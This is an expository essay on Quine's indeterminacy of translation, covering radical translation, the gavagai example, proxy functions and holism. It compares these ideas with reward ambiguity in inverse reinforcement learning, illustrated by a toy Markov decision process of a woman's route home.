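# Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the ambiguity of rewards inferred from behaviour

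## Working out what someone means and what someone wants

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two complete schemes for translating one language into another could both fit everything speakers of the first are disposed to say and do, and still conflict with each other. In such a case, he thought, no fact makes either scheme the right one. This claim is known as the indeterminacy of translation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods in computer science, which infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, face a similar problem, because many different goals fit the same behaviour, however much of it researchers record.

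In both tasks, an observer uses a person's behaviour to infer something less visible, either what she means by a sentence or what she wants when she takes the long way home. Most people do both all day without noticing. Psychologists call part of this skill "theory of mind", the capacity to infer another agent's beliefs and desires from what the agent does, and *Showing versus Doing* (2026) notes that researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to model it.

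### Translating from behaviour alone

Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language no outsider knows, without an interpreter or a related language to help her. He called this radical translation, and admitted that nobody does it in quite this pure form, since some chain of go-betweens usually turns up. Her data are what happens around the speakers, particularly what strikes their eyes and ears, and their observable behaviour. She can also put a native sentence to people as a question in different circumstances and note whether they agree, disagree or do neither. At first, she has to guess even which words mean yes and no. Quine suggests, among other things, that she repeat a speaker's remark back to him and note which of the two candidate words he answers with, since people usually agree with what they have just said.

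The linguist can match sentences about conspicuous present events, such as the remark people make when a rabbit runs past, by comparing their stimulus meanings. A sentence's stimulus meaning consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt dissent. But most of a language concerns things like the past, the gods or why the crops failed, and nothing in view prompts agreement with such sentences one by one. To translate them, she divides utterances into recurring pieces, lists the pieces as words, equates many of them with English words and adds rules of grammar. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they give her a translation manual, which pairs every sentence of one language with a sentence of another.

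Quine's thesis is that linguists could write different translation manuals, "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another".

A behavioural disposition is what someone would say or do in a given circumstance, whether or not the circumstance ever arises. Quine compares dispositions to solubility, which a lump of sugar has even if it never leaves the bowl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* adds that for Quine a speaker's disposition is a physical state, presumably of the brain, much as a glass's fragility is a matter of its physical structure. So according to Quine's thesis, even if a linguist knew how every speaker would answer every question on every possible occasion, rival translation manuals would still fit all of that evidence.

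Quine says that, for countless sentences, each of two rival translation manuals gives a translation that the other rules out. He allows that the manuals have less room to conflict when a sentence is more firmly tied to present circumstances, so they will hardly differ over remarks about rain. They differ where the tie is loose, and both still fit the evidence because a departure in one place can offset a departure in another. For example, a manual can offset an odd translation of a word with a correspondingly odd translation of the constructions in which the word appears.

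The argument so far is that such manuals are possible. Quine conceded that an actual pair would be hard to produce, since somebody would have to translate a whole language twice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in late work he called the thesis, as applied to whole sentences, a "conjecture".

Quine limits the linguist to public behaviour because, as the first sentence of his preface puts it, "Language is a social art." A child learns when to say what from cues that other people can observe too. Adults encourage a child to say "ouch" when the child winces or has visibly taken a knock, and discourage it when nothing seems wrong, without ever feeling the child's pain. Even if the linguist could look inside a speaker's head, Quine would not have her do so, because she wants the usage that the community shares, and each speaker's wiring is the product of a different history. He wrote in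 *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), in a passage quoted in Decock's *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics* (2010), that psychologists may choose whether to be behaviourists, but "in linguistics one has no choice".

According to Decock, many philosophers have complained that the thought experiment rests on an obsolete behaviourism. Quine agreed that his thesis follows from his behaviourism and denied that this counts against either. A critic can most easily resist the step from learning to meaning. If people learn a language from public cues, those cues are enough to teach it, but it doesn't obviously follow that meaning contains nothing further, since two children might understand the same training differently. Quine would reply that if a difference could never show in anything the children said or did, it is not part of the language they share.

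### Inferring goals from behaviour alone

The standard mathematical setting for inferring what someone wants is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in; a set of actions; transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action; a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards; and a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the reward function gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. If successive steps earn r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, their total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest possible expected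 total.

Suppose a woman walks home from her office each evening, either through the park or along a busy road. Both routes take two steps. The states are the office, the park, the road and home. Her actions are the turnings she can take, and the transitions are certain. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The step that brings her home earns 10, stepping into the park earns 2 because she enjoys it, and stepping onto the road earns nothing. The park route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the road route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so her optimal policy is to walk through the park.

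In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and an algorithm finds a good policy. IRL infers the rewards from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which described the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Optimality is a large assumption, because it means the observer takes the woman to be getting what she wants as efficiently as anyone could. An observer who drops it has to work out her competence as well as her goals.

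Someone who only wanted to reproduce her walk could copy the policy without inferring rewards. People infer rewards because they can be used to predict behaviour in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL together with an older tradition in economics that does much the same thing, and one of their examples is the Danish tax on new cars. The tax had long been among the highest in the world and had varied little, so there was no record of how Danes behave when it is low. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used how Danish car owners bought and traded cars under the high tax to estimate what they want, and then computed what they would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars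 and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is closer to the woman's walk. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences, including how they trade distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using these preferences scored 16 to 24 per cent better on a measure of global route quality.

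Even with four states, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Perhaps the woman cares nothing for the park and dislikes traffic, so that the park earns 0 and the road −2. The park route now totals 9 and the road route 7, so she still walks through the park. An observer who watched her every evening for a lifetime could not tell which account of her is true. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that, with most kinds of data, several reward functions fit equally well even when the data are unlimited. They call the reward partially identifiable, and a plainer name for the problem is reward ambiguity.

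But suppose the council digs an underpass, with no trees and no traffic, that takes her home in a single step.

| Route | Total if she enjoys the park | Total if she dislikes traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 11 | 9 |
| Busy road | 9 | 7 |
| Underpass | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a woman walks through a park rather than along a busy road. If the council built an underpass, she would keep to the park if she enjoys it, but take the underpass if she only dislikes traffic. A policy specifies what she does in every state of one Markov decision process, whereas her behavioural dispositions cover every possible circumstance, including streets the council never builds. Two accounts of her can therefore agree about her policy but disagree about her dispositions.

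### Facts nobody knows and facts that are not there

Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several accounts, though one of them may still be true. Suppose someone drops a coin into a furnace before anyone has read its date, and every surviving trace fits both 1987 and 1988. The coin had one of those dates, but nobody will ever find out which.

A choice between several accounts is indeterminate when the evidence fits all of them and nothing further makes one of them true. Quine's phrase for this is that there is "no fact of the matter". For example, if two surveyors measure a field, one in metres and the other in feet, and argue over which unit is correct, even a complete description of the field would not settle the argument, because the question has no answer. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* explains that his claim about the meanings of foreign sentences is that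 "there isn't anything there to be found", not that they are hard to find out or that finite beings always have incomplete evidence.

The surveyors' case can make Quine's claim look less radical than it is. A length in metres doesn't conflict with the same length in feet, since anyone can convert one into the other. Rewards have a similar harmless ambiguity. Doubling every number in the woman's reward function doesn't change her preferences, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats such rescaling as unproblematic for that reason. Quine claims that his translation manuals conflict outright, with no conversion between them, and that there is still nothing for the better-informed linguist to be right about. His critics find it hard to accept both claims together.

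When two accounts fit the evidence equally well, that alone does not show whether any fact decides between them. The evidence fails to settle both the question about the coin and the one about the units, but a glance at the coin before it went into the furnace would have settled the first, while nothing, known or unknown, would settle the second. The two accounts of the woman are like the coin, since an underpass would distinguish them. Quine's thesis concerns rival translations that would remain after every such test, even if all the speakers' dispositions to behave were known. A philosopher could still say that a hidden fact decides between them. Quine denied this because he held that in language such a fact could consist only in physical facts, which for a translator means facts about behaviour. His conclusion depends on that further premise, so anyone extending it to another subject,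 including preferences, has to ask whether the premise holds there too.

Five questions bring out what is at stake between any pair of rival interpretations. The woman's walk supplies sample answers.

1. What is the evidence? Here it is a record of which way she walks home, with the streets as they are.
2. What are the rivals? She enjoys the park, or she dislikes traffic.
3. What in each rival offsets the difference? The 2 points that one account credits to the park do the work that the other account gets from docking the road 2 points.
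4. What further evidence would separate them? Her behaviour once there is an underpass would, and so would a true account of what she would do if there were one.
5. What turns on the choice? For giving her directions tonight, nothing. For deciding whether to dig the underpass, a good deal.

Answers to the fourth question can differ greatly in strength. The evidence may be easy to get, it may be lost, like the coin, or there may be no possible observation that would count as getting it. Only the last case could support Quine's conclusion.

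Skalse and colleagues give a precise test for when ambiguity matters in practice. Ambiguity in the data is harmless for a given use if any two reward functions that cannot be told apart from the data would also give the same result in that use. The standard for translation is looser. Quine judged communication by how smoothly conversation goes and how well each party can predict the other, and by that measure two conflicting manuals might both be good.

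## Gavagai: one word and the things it could refer to

In Quine's best-known example of radical translation, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. Quine admits that in practice she would try the sentence on only a couple more occasions, to rule out "White" and "Animal", and then move on. He makes her go slowly because he wants to separate the claim that speakers use the sentence "Gavagai" as we use the sentence "Rabbit" from the claim that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. He thinks her evidence supports the first claim but leaves the second open.

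### Finding out what prompts a yes

The linguist has to ask her informant "Gavagai?" rather than just wait for people to talk. Suppose the language has short sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People offer one remark at a time, so if she only listened, she would hear the three sentences on different occasions and never discover that a man who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal".

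To use the speaker's answers, the linguist has to know how he expresses agreement. Gestures are a poor guide. Quine notes that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. In his example, she keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" as answers but doesn't know which means yes. Besides echoing people's remarks back to them, she can answer their remarks with each word in turn and see which leaves them calmer. If "Evet" does, she takes it to mean yes. She may have to reverse this choice much later if she can't make sense of the rest of the language.

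A yes in the presence of a rabbit is still weak evidence. If a hunter has gone off after a giraffe, the informant will agree all day that he has, whether or not a rabbit is in front of him. The linguist wants to know that the sight of the rabbit produced the yes, and she can find out by getting a different answer just before it. Quine builds this into a definition. A stimulation σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S, for a given speaker, if there is a stimulation σ′ such that

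1. if he received σ′ and someone then asked him S, he would dissent, and
2. if he next received σ and someone asked him S again, he would assent.

Swapping "assent" and "dissent" in the definition gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the two classes. A stimulus meaning is relative to a speaker, a date and a limit on how long a stimulation may last, which Quine calls the modulus. Because it is defined by dispositions, it includes stimulations that will never occur.

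"Gavagai", "Red" and "It hurts" are occasion sentences, which a speaker assents to or dissents from only when a fresh stimulation prompts him. The remark about the giraffe is a standing sentence. The informant can repeat yesterday's verdict on it without any new stimulation, so its stimulus meaning is sparse.

Quine matches stimulations rather than rabbits because the speaker's answers depend on what reaches his eyes. The speaker would say yes to a good enough fake rabbit, as he would to a real one, and he might not answer at all if he saw a real rabbit in bad light. In *Word and Object*, a visual stimulation is a pattern of light falling on the eye over a short stretch of time, since a rabbit image that flashed up for an instant in an otherwise rabbitless scene might not convince anybody. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) identifies it with the set of sensory receptors that fire on an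 occasion, in the order they fire. He also starts from whole sentences and their stimulations so that one can study how people use the sentences without deciding in advance what objects, if any, the words in them refer to. A linguist who wrote "responds to rabbits" in her notebook would be assuming an answer to the question the example is about.

Even with a clear yes and a clear no, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not have exactly the same stimulus meaning. The informant may say "Evet" to a twitch in the grass because he saw rabbits there an hour ago. The linguist can remove such discrepancies by asking other people at other times. But that will not help if everyone there associates rabbits with a local rabbit-fly, with long wings and an erratic flight, that she has never heard of. They will all say yes to a blurred animal with the fly nearby, and she would not. Quine doubts that any experiment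 could separate what people there know about rabbits from what "Gavagai" means. Someone who had watched the community from the beginning would have seen its dispositions change as people learned about the fly, and could describe the change equally well as new knowledge or as a new use of the sentence. So the linguist settles for a close match between the two stimulus meanings.

This matters more for some sentences than for others. The stimulus meaning of "Red" hardly differs between English speakers, but that of "Bachelor" differs widely, because the faces that prompt a yes depend on whom the speaker knows. Quine calls an occasion sentence more observational the more nearly its stimulus meanings agree across the community, and he calls highly observational ones observation sentences. In 1992 he defined them more simply as sentences on which speakers can agree outright when they witness the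 occasion. For such sentences he was willing to treat stimulus meaning as meaning. "Gavagai" is one of them, so the linguist's guess about the remark is an ordinary hypothesis that is either right or wrong, and she has good evidence that it is right.

The weak point in this construction is its reliance on assent. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, asks what makes a noise or gesture a case of assent, as opposed to how a linguist might recognise one. It can't be an inner act of agreement, because Quine allows only public evidence. Quine at one point suggested activity in the muscles, but muscle fibres aren't ordinarily visible, and there is no reason to expect one person's fibres to correspond to another's. The only remaining option George finds is that assent is whatever a correct translation manual pairs with "yes". But on Quine's account a manual is correct if it matches stimulus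 meanings, and stimulus meaning is defined partly in terms of assent, so the account is circular.

George concludes that Quine cannot state his thesis, because he has no description of the data that is independent of the translation manuals. This circularity is a real defect, and it most damages the claim that observation sentences have a right translation however the rest of the language is translated. It doesn't obviously support the linguist's claim about what "gavagai" refers to, because if her translation of an expression as "yes" is also a guess within the manual, she has more freedom in translating.

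### From the remark to the word

Quine writes "Gavagai" with a capital for the remark and "gavagai" without one for the word. Suppose the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match as closely as possible. The word "gavagai" could still be true of rabbits, of undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear or a foot still on the animal), or of rabbit stages, the brief slices that make up a rabbit's life as frames make up a film. Quine also lists the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, and the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever a speaker has one of these in front of him, he has the others too, so any stimulation that prompts a yes on one reading prompts a yes on all of them. The parts have to be undetached because a severed rabbit's foot would not prompt anyone to say "Gavagai".

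Pointing can't settle what "gavagai" refers to, because a linguist who points at a rabbit also points at a part of a rabbit and at a stage of one. She has to add a question about sameness or number, such as "Is this the same gavagai as that?" Suppose she points at a rabbit's ear and then at its foot, asks this question in the speaker's language, and hears "Evet". If the expression she used for "is the same as" does mean that, the answer rules out rabbit parts, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But Quine argues that she had to translate that expression too, and could have translated it otherwise. Another linguist, who takes gavagais to be rabbit parts, will translate it as "is part of the same rabbit as", and the yes then fits his translation manual as well as hers.

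| | Rabbit manual | Part manual | Stage manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| the expression used to ask about sameness | is the same as | is part of the same rabbit as | is a stage of the same rabbit as |
| ear and foot of one rabbit: "Evet" | it is one rabbit | both belong to one rabbit | both moments belong to one rabbit's life |
| two rabbits side by side: "Yok" | they are two rabbits | the parts belong to different rabbits | the stages belong to different rabbits |

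The same happens with counting. If the linguist asks how many gavagais there are and hears the word for one, the translator who takes "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts takes the question to be how many animals the parts in view belong to. Quine argues that English speakers pick out objects using articles, plurals, pronouns, "is", "same", numerals and other such devices, and that a linguist can identify their counterparts in another language only together. A dog can show by its behaviour that two things strike it as alike, but the question of whether two pointings pick out one and the same object arises only for someone who has these devices.

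The linguist's pairings here are part of her analytical hypotheses. By questioning speakers, she can translate observation sentences. She can also find their word for "not", because it turns a short sentence that someone accepts into one that he rejects, and she can find "and" and "or" in a similar way. She can identify the sentences people would assent to after any stimulation, and the pairs of occasion sentences that always get the same verdict from the same person. Her analytical hypotheses should respect all these findings, but within those limits she can choose. The hypothesis that the remark "Gavagai" matches the remark "Rabbit" can be right or wrong, because their stimulus meanings are either alike or not. Quine says that there isn't even an objective matter to be right or wrong about in the hypothesis that "gavagai" means "rabbit" and not "rabbit part". This is the inscrutability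 of reference.

Nobody, including Quine, recommends the manual that translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part". Linguists expect a short word to refer to a conspicuous whole object, and Quine accepts this as a working rule, provided they don't mistake it for a discovery about how people speak. The choice of manual also makes little practical difference, since a visitor who asks for a gavagai for dinner will get a whole rabbit whichever manual he uses.

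### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

The swap is harder than the table suggests. A translator who changes the noun and adjusts "same" must still deal with every other sentence in which the noun can appear, and the best-known criticisms of the example concern sentences where the adjustment no longer seems to work. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2007) collects these criticisms.

In 1975 the philosopher Gareth Evans asked how a translator who takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part" would handle "white". Speakers will refuse to call a brown rabbit with one white foot a white gavagai, even though the foot is a white rabbit part.

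- He can let "white" be true of white things. The foot is a white thing and an undetached rabbit part, so his manual wrongly makes "white gavagai" true of something on the scene.
- He can let "white" be true of the parts of white rabbits. That deals with the foot, but then "white house" comes out wrong.
- He can let "white" be true of the parts of any white thing. Houses are all right again, but the white foot is itself a white thing and its toes are parts of it, so the brown rabbit is back.

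Jerry Fodor's version (1993) uses two nouns. Suppose the language has a word for rabbits and a word for ears. Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, and speakers will say so. But if the rabbit word is true of undetached rabbit parts and the ear word is true of undetached ear parts, then both words are true of the tip of a rabbit's ear. "Something is both a gavagai and an ear" would then be true, though speakers reject it.

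In Williams's summary, Evans argued that a translator who uses the stage manual will get tense wrong in one of two ways. Either whatever is true of one stage of a rabbit becomes true of all its stages, so that a rabbit that ever runs is always running, or "a rabbit was running" can come out true of a rabbit that no longer exists.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Mark Richard (1997) and especially Christopher Hookway (1988) argued that the strategy of looking for awkward sentences must fail, because a translator can always find further translations that fit them, however odd or complicated. Quine counted "all" and "some", like the plural and "same", among the devices that stimulus meaning does not determine. So the part translator may render the speakers' form "Some F is a G" as "Some part of an F belongs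 to an F that has exactly the same parts as a G". No rabbit has exactly the same parts as an ear, so Fodor's sentence is false again. The brown rabbit doesn't have exactly the same parts as any white thing, so the same device handles Evans's foot, and it works for houses too. The translator still renders "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" throughout.

An existing view about objects can repair the stage manual. Some philosophers, including Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley, hold that ordinary things are momentary stages. On their view, a bent candle was straight this morning because a different stage, its counterpart, was straight then. A translator can likewise say that a present rabbit stage "was running" if an earlier stage of the same rabbit ran. A dead rabbit has no present stage, so the manual doesn't wrongly count anything as true of it. Williams thinks that Richard and Crispin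 Wright answered Evans's particular arguments about tense, but he complains that nobody in the debate had described the rival interpretations in detail. He sets out to do so for a fragment of English with times and possible worlds, and grants that a full defence would have to cover natural language as a whole.

Evans's and Fodor's objections defeat the short version of the example, which changes only a noun and one other phrase. A longer version, which changes more phrases, probably survives them. Nobody in this exchange has produced an entire translation manual, but the critics chose the awkward sentences themselves, and repairs exist for those.

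Critics can still object that the repaired part manual refers to whole rabbits in almost every line. "Part of the same rabbit" mentions a rabbit, and so does the rule for "some", so one could fairly call it a disguised rabbit manual. Evans had a principle that would turn this suspicion into an argument. As Williams reads him, he held that a theory of what words mean should be as simple as possible, and that a predicate should therefore apply to things whose boundaries in space and time its users are sensitive to. People who say "gavagai" care where the animal stops and when it dies, but not about the boundaries of its arbitrary parts. Quine can accept that the rabbit manual is simpler, but he denies that a manual's simplicity is evidence of anything in the speaker. Whether it is evidence depends on what one thinks a manual is for. Someone who thinks it describes a structure in the speaker's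 head that produces his sentences has a reason to favour the simpler manual, because a roundabout structure would be an odd thing for a child to acquire, but this reason doesn't apply if one sees a manual as a tool for getting on with the speaker.

The principle is also weaker against stages than against parts. If Sider and Hawley are right, English speakers have been referring to rabbit stages all along without noticing. The way people use the word "rabbit" has evidently not settled this disagreement among philosophers, which supports Quine's claim that use leaves the question open. The disagreement does not support his further claim that the question is empty, since Sider and Hawley think they have found the correct answer.

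### Proxy functions

In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) Quine reinterprets a whole language at once, so his argument doesn't depend on finding clever reinterpretations of particular sentences. He uses a function f that assigns to every object x another object, its proxy f(x), with different proxies for different objects. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x). A predicate that was true of the Ps is now true of their proxies, so "is a P" becomes "is the f of a P". Every sentence keeps its truth value.

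Suppose a world contains three objects: a rabbit called Flopsy, an oak and a pebble. The function f maps the rabbit to the oak, the oak to the pebble and the pebble to the rabbit.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Interpretation through f |
|---|---|---|
| "Flopsy" | the rabbit | the oak |
| "the oak" | the oak | the pebble |
| "the pebble" | the pebble | the rabbit |
| "is alive" | true of the rabbit and the oak | true of the oak and the pebble |
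| "is larger than" | oak to rabbit, oak to pebble, rabbit to pebble | pebble to oak, pebble to rabbit, oak to rabbit |

"Flopsy is alive" was true because the rabbit is alive. It is still true, because "Flopsy" now refers to the oak and "alive" now applies to the proxies of living things, which include the oak. "The pebble is alive" was false and still is, because "the pebble" now refers to the rabbit, which is the proxy of the pebble, and the pebble is not alive. "Something alive is larger than Flopsy" was true because of the oak. It is now true because of the pebble, which is the proxy of a living thing and stands in the reinterpreted "larger" relation to the oak.

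The general proof starts with the simplest sentences and moves to those built from them. If a is the object that a name refers to, then f(a) is among the proxies of the Ps exactly when a is a P, because no two objects share a proxy. So the simplest sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built from these with "not", "and" and "or" also keep theirs, which depend only on the truth values of their parts. "Something is P" keeps its truth value because there is a P exactly when there is a proxy of a P. A relation such as "larger than" is reinterpreted to hold between f(a) and f(b) exactly when the original relation holds between a and b. Identity needs no reinterpretation, since f(a) and f(b) are the same object exactly when a and b are, and so sentences about how many Ps there are also keep their truth values.

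The function can be as strange as we like. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout on Quine, uses one that maps each object to the rest of the world. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of anything that consists of the whole universe minus one tall thing. "Harry is tall" has the same truth value as before.

None of this changes the linguist's evidence. Her observation sentences are linked to stimulations as whole sentences, so the light that prompted "Gavagai" still prompts it when the word in it refers to an oak. George's difficulty about assent doesn't affect the argument either, because however the evidence should be described, reinterpreting through f leaves it unchanged if it attaches to whole sentences. According to George, Quine came to think this was his most compelling argument for the inscrutability of reference.

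The stronger argument is open to an objection that the argument from rabbit parts avoids. Many philosophers think that "rabbit" refers to rabbits partly because rabbits cause people to use the word. In the toy world, the oak has no such connection with "Flopsy". As Williams points out, the gavagai candidates are all in and around the places where one would expect to find rabbits, so anyone who believes in a causal condition on reference still has to deal with them, but can dismiss most proxies at once. Defenders of the stronger argument reply that the sentence "Rabbits cause people to say 'rabbit'" also keeps its truth value under f, because "cause" is reinterpreted along with everything else. Williams associates this reply with Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam. David Lewis opposed it, and at first sight his objection is a good one. A causal condition requires the word and its object to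 stand in a causal relation, and finding a reading of "cause" that makes a sentence about causes true does not meet that requirement.

The rival interpretations in the proxy argument certainly fit every sentence, but a theorist who thinks causes fix reference can reject them. Causes do not settle the choice between rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages, but the fit of these rivals with the whole language depends on compensating adjustments that people have worked out only for fragments of it. The causal objection to the proxy argument did not trouble Quine because he did not count causal relations between words and things as part of the linguist's data. Anyone who does count them should find the argument from rabbit stages more troubling than the proxy argument.

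### Reference at home

If Quine's argument applies to foreigners, it should also apply to one's neighbours and to oneself. In 1987 John Searle objected that this reduces the argument to absurdity, because an English speaker surely knows that by "rabbit" he means rabbits and not rabbit parts.

Quine's considered answer was that his position does not deny that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Within one's own language, he wrote, reference is "unproblematic but trivial": "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and "London" refers to London, whatever that is. Reference is inscrutable only when one translates somebody else. George explains how Quine could hold both views without contradiction. When an English speaker says that a French speaker's "lapin" refers to rabbits, he is adopting a translation manual that pairs "lapin" with "rabbit", not reporting a hidden link between the word and some animals. If several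 manuals do equally well, no further question remains about which animals or parts the French speaker really means. When the English speaker says that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, he is not translating, so he has no manual to choose.

Quine's ontological relativity is the claim that what another person's words refer to has an answer only relative to a way of pairing her words with one's own. George distinguishes this from the inscrutability of reference, though Quine tended to conflate the two. Someone could agree that reference is relative to a translation manual and still think that only one manual is correct. Arguing that many are correct requires the proxy functions or the rabbit parts.

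The answer to Searle is consistent. "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true on every reinterpretation, because the word the speaker mentions and the word he uses change reference together. Under the toy function, the sentence is a truth about an oak. The speaker's confidence in the sentence is therefore justified. Searle wanted that confidence to show that the speaker's word is tied to rabbits and not to their proxies, but it doesn't. Quine holds that there is no standpoint outside every language from which anyone could ask for more.

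In his later writings Quine also relaxes his account of the evidence. *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), a teaching handout of passages from Quine, includes one in which he drops the idea that speaker and linguist share a stimulus meaning. "Gavagai" has its stimulus meaning for the speaker, and "Rabbit" has its own for the linguist. She notices that he says "Gavagai" where she, in his position, might have said "Rabbit", so she tries saying "Gavagai" on similar occasions and looks for approval. Translation manuals are then better or worse rather than right or wrong. This removes the need to compare two people's nerve endings, but George's complaint still applies, since Quine never said in behavioural terms what fluent conversation consists in.

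In the preface to the revised *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine mentions that he changed the title of one section from "Ontological relativity" to "Ontology defused". By then he was reserving the phrase "indeterminacy of translation" for a different kind of disagreement between translation manuals. One reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the rabbit manual and the part manual never disagree about whether a speaker has said something true. They disagree about what his true sentences are about, whereas Quine also believed that rival manuals could disagree about whether a whole sentence is true.

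## A foreign physics: rival translations of whole sentences

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine complained that readers had mistaken the gavagai example for the basis of his doctrine and hoped to refute the doctrine by solving the example. He wrote that the example showed at best that nothing settles what a word refers to, though the whole sentence still has a good translation. His argument that translations of whole sentences can conflict starts from the relation between scientific theories and their evidence.

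### Holism

Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) rejects reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to some construction out of terms for immediate experience. If reductionism were true, a translator could in principle translate any foreign sentence by finding out which experiences bear it out and pairing it with the English sentence that the same experiences bear out. Quine thought that few sentences have experiences of their own in this way. He wrote that our statements about the world face experience "not individually, but only as a corporate body", a view called holism.

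An episode from astronomy shows what he had in mind. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They had derived the prediction from Newton's law of gravitation, a list of the known planets, estimates of their masses and a lot of arithmetic, and any of these could have been wrong. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and added an unseen planet to the list. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. He later tried to explain a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found. In 1915 Einstein explained the irregularity by replacing Newton's law.

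So when a prediction fails, a scientist can keep almost any sentence if she makes enough changes elsewhere. Quine pictured the whole of science as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Observation sentences lie at the edge, logic and mathematics at the centre, and sentences such as "Neutrinos have mass" in between. Scientists who repair the fabric in different places can end up with different theories that fit the same observations.

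Holism also explains why stimulus meaning, the linguist's best tool, fails when she moves from sentences about rabbits to theoretical ones. She could translate "Gavagai" by its stimulus meaning because what people knew about the local rabbit-fly affected their answers only a little. Answers to a theoretical sentence depend almost entirely on background knowledge. The same streak in a detector will prompt one physicist to say yes and another to say no, depending on what each believes about the detector.

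Many theoretical sentences are even harder to translate. Suppose a physicist is so sure that neutrinos have mass that no sight or sound would change his answer. His stimulus meaning for "Neutrinos have mass" is then empty, since it could contain only stimulations that changed his answer. It is also empty for "Space-time is curved", which he accepts just as firmly, and for "The sun goes round the earth", which he firmly rejects. The linguist can record that he accepts the first two sentences and rejects the third, but she can't tell from his answers what the sentences mean.

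Philosophers had already stopped translating word by word when building theories. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), Quine credits Frege and Russell with the idea that the sentence is the primary vehicle of meaning. Hume had to say which sense impressions a body was, but philosophers who accepted this idea could instead try to translate whole sentences about bodies into whole sentences about impressions. Quine goes further in the same essay. If the sentences of a theory have meaning only together, he argues, a translator can justify their translations only as a whole. A change in how one sentence is translated can then make up for a change in another.

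### Two translators and one astronomer

Quine's 1970 argument needs a strong version of underdetermination. Everyone agrees that the observations made so far leave physics open, since later ones may contradict it. Quine imagines attaching every place and date to every observation sentence, whether or not anyone was there to look. Some of the resulting sentences are true ("Rain", at a certain spot in the Pacific on a certain night in 1412) and the rest are false. He holds that physicists could know all the true ones and still have a choice between theories that contradict each other.

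Newton's physics gives a simple example of two theories that contradict each other but fit the same observations. Newton believed in absolute space, in which a body can be at rest outright, not just relative to something else. Let theory A be his laws plus the claim that the sun (strictly, the centre of the solar system) is at rest. Let theory B be the same laws plus the claim that the whole universe, including the sun, is drifting towards the pole star at a steady five kilometres a second. A and B contradict each other about the sun. But by Newton's laws, a steady drift shared by everything has no observable effect, just as a passenger below deck can't tell a smoothly moving ship from one in harbour.

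Suppose two translators, Anna and Ben, both accept A. They visit a foreign astronomer and match all his observation sentences with their own. In his theoretical work he assigns each body two quantities, "ruma" and "telo". The sun's ruma is always zero, and a body's telo is its ruma plus five kilometres a second towards the pole star. He uses ruma to work out collisions and telo in his star tables. Anna takes "ruma" to mean velocity, and Ben takes "telo" to mean velocity.

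| What the astronomer accepts | Anna's translation | Ben's translation |
|---|---|---|
| "The sun's ruma is zero" | The sun is at rest | The sun is moving exactly with the universal drift |
| "The sun's telo is five, polewards" | The sun's velocity, plus five polewards, comes to five polewards | The sun is moving towards the pole star at five kilometres a second |
| "The moon's ruma differs from the earth's by one" | The moon moves at one kilometre a second relative to the earth | The moon moves at one kilometre a second relative to the earth |

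Anna concludes that the astronomer believes A. Ben concludes that he believes B, which both think is false. Each translator has to use a clumsy phrase, but in a different place.

Anna and Ben can't settle the matter by showing the astronomer something new in the sky, because A and B agree about everything that can be seen there. They can't settle it by asking him whether the sun is at rest, either. They would have to ask in his language, using "ruma", "telo" or some other word that he applies to the sun but not to the moon, and each would translate the question and the answer in their own way. Quine makes both points about his own A and B, which he leaves unnamed. He says the translators' choice would depend only on which scheme they happened to find first.

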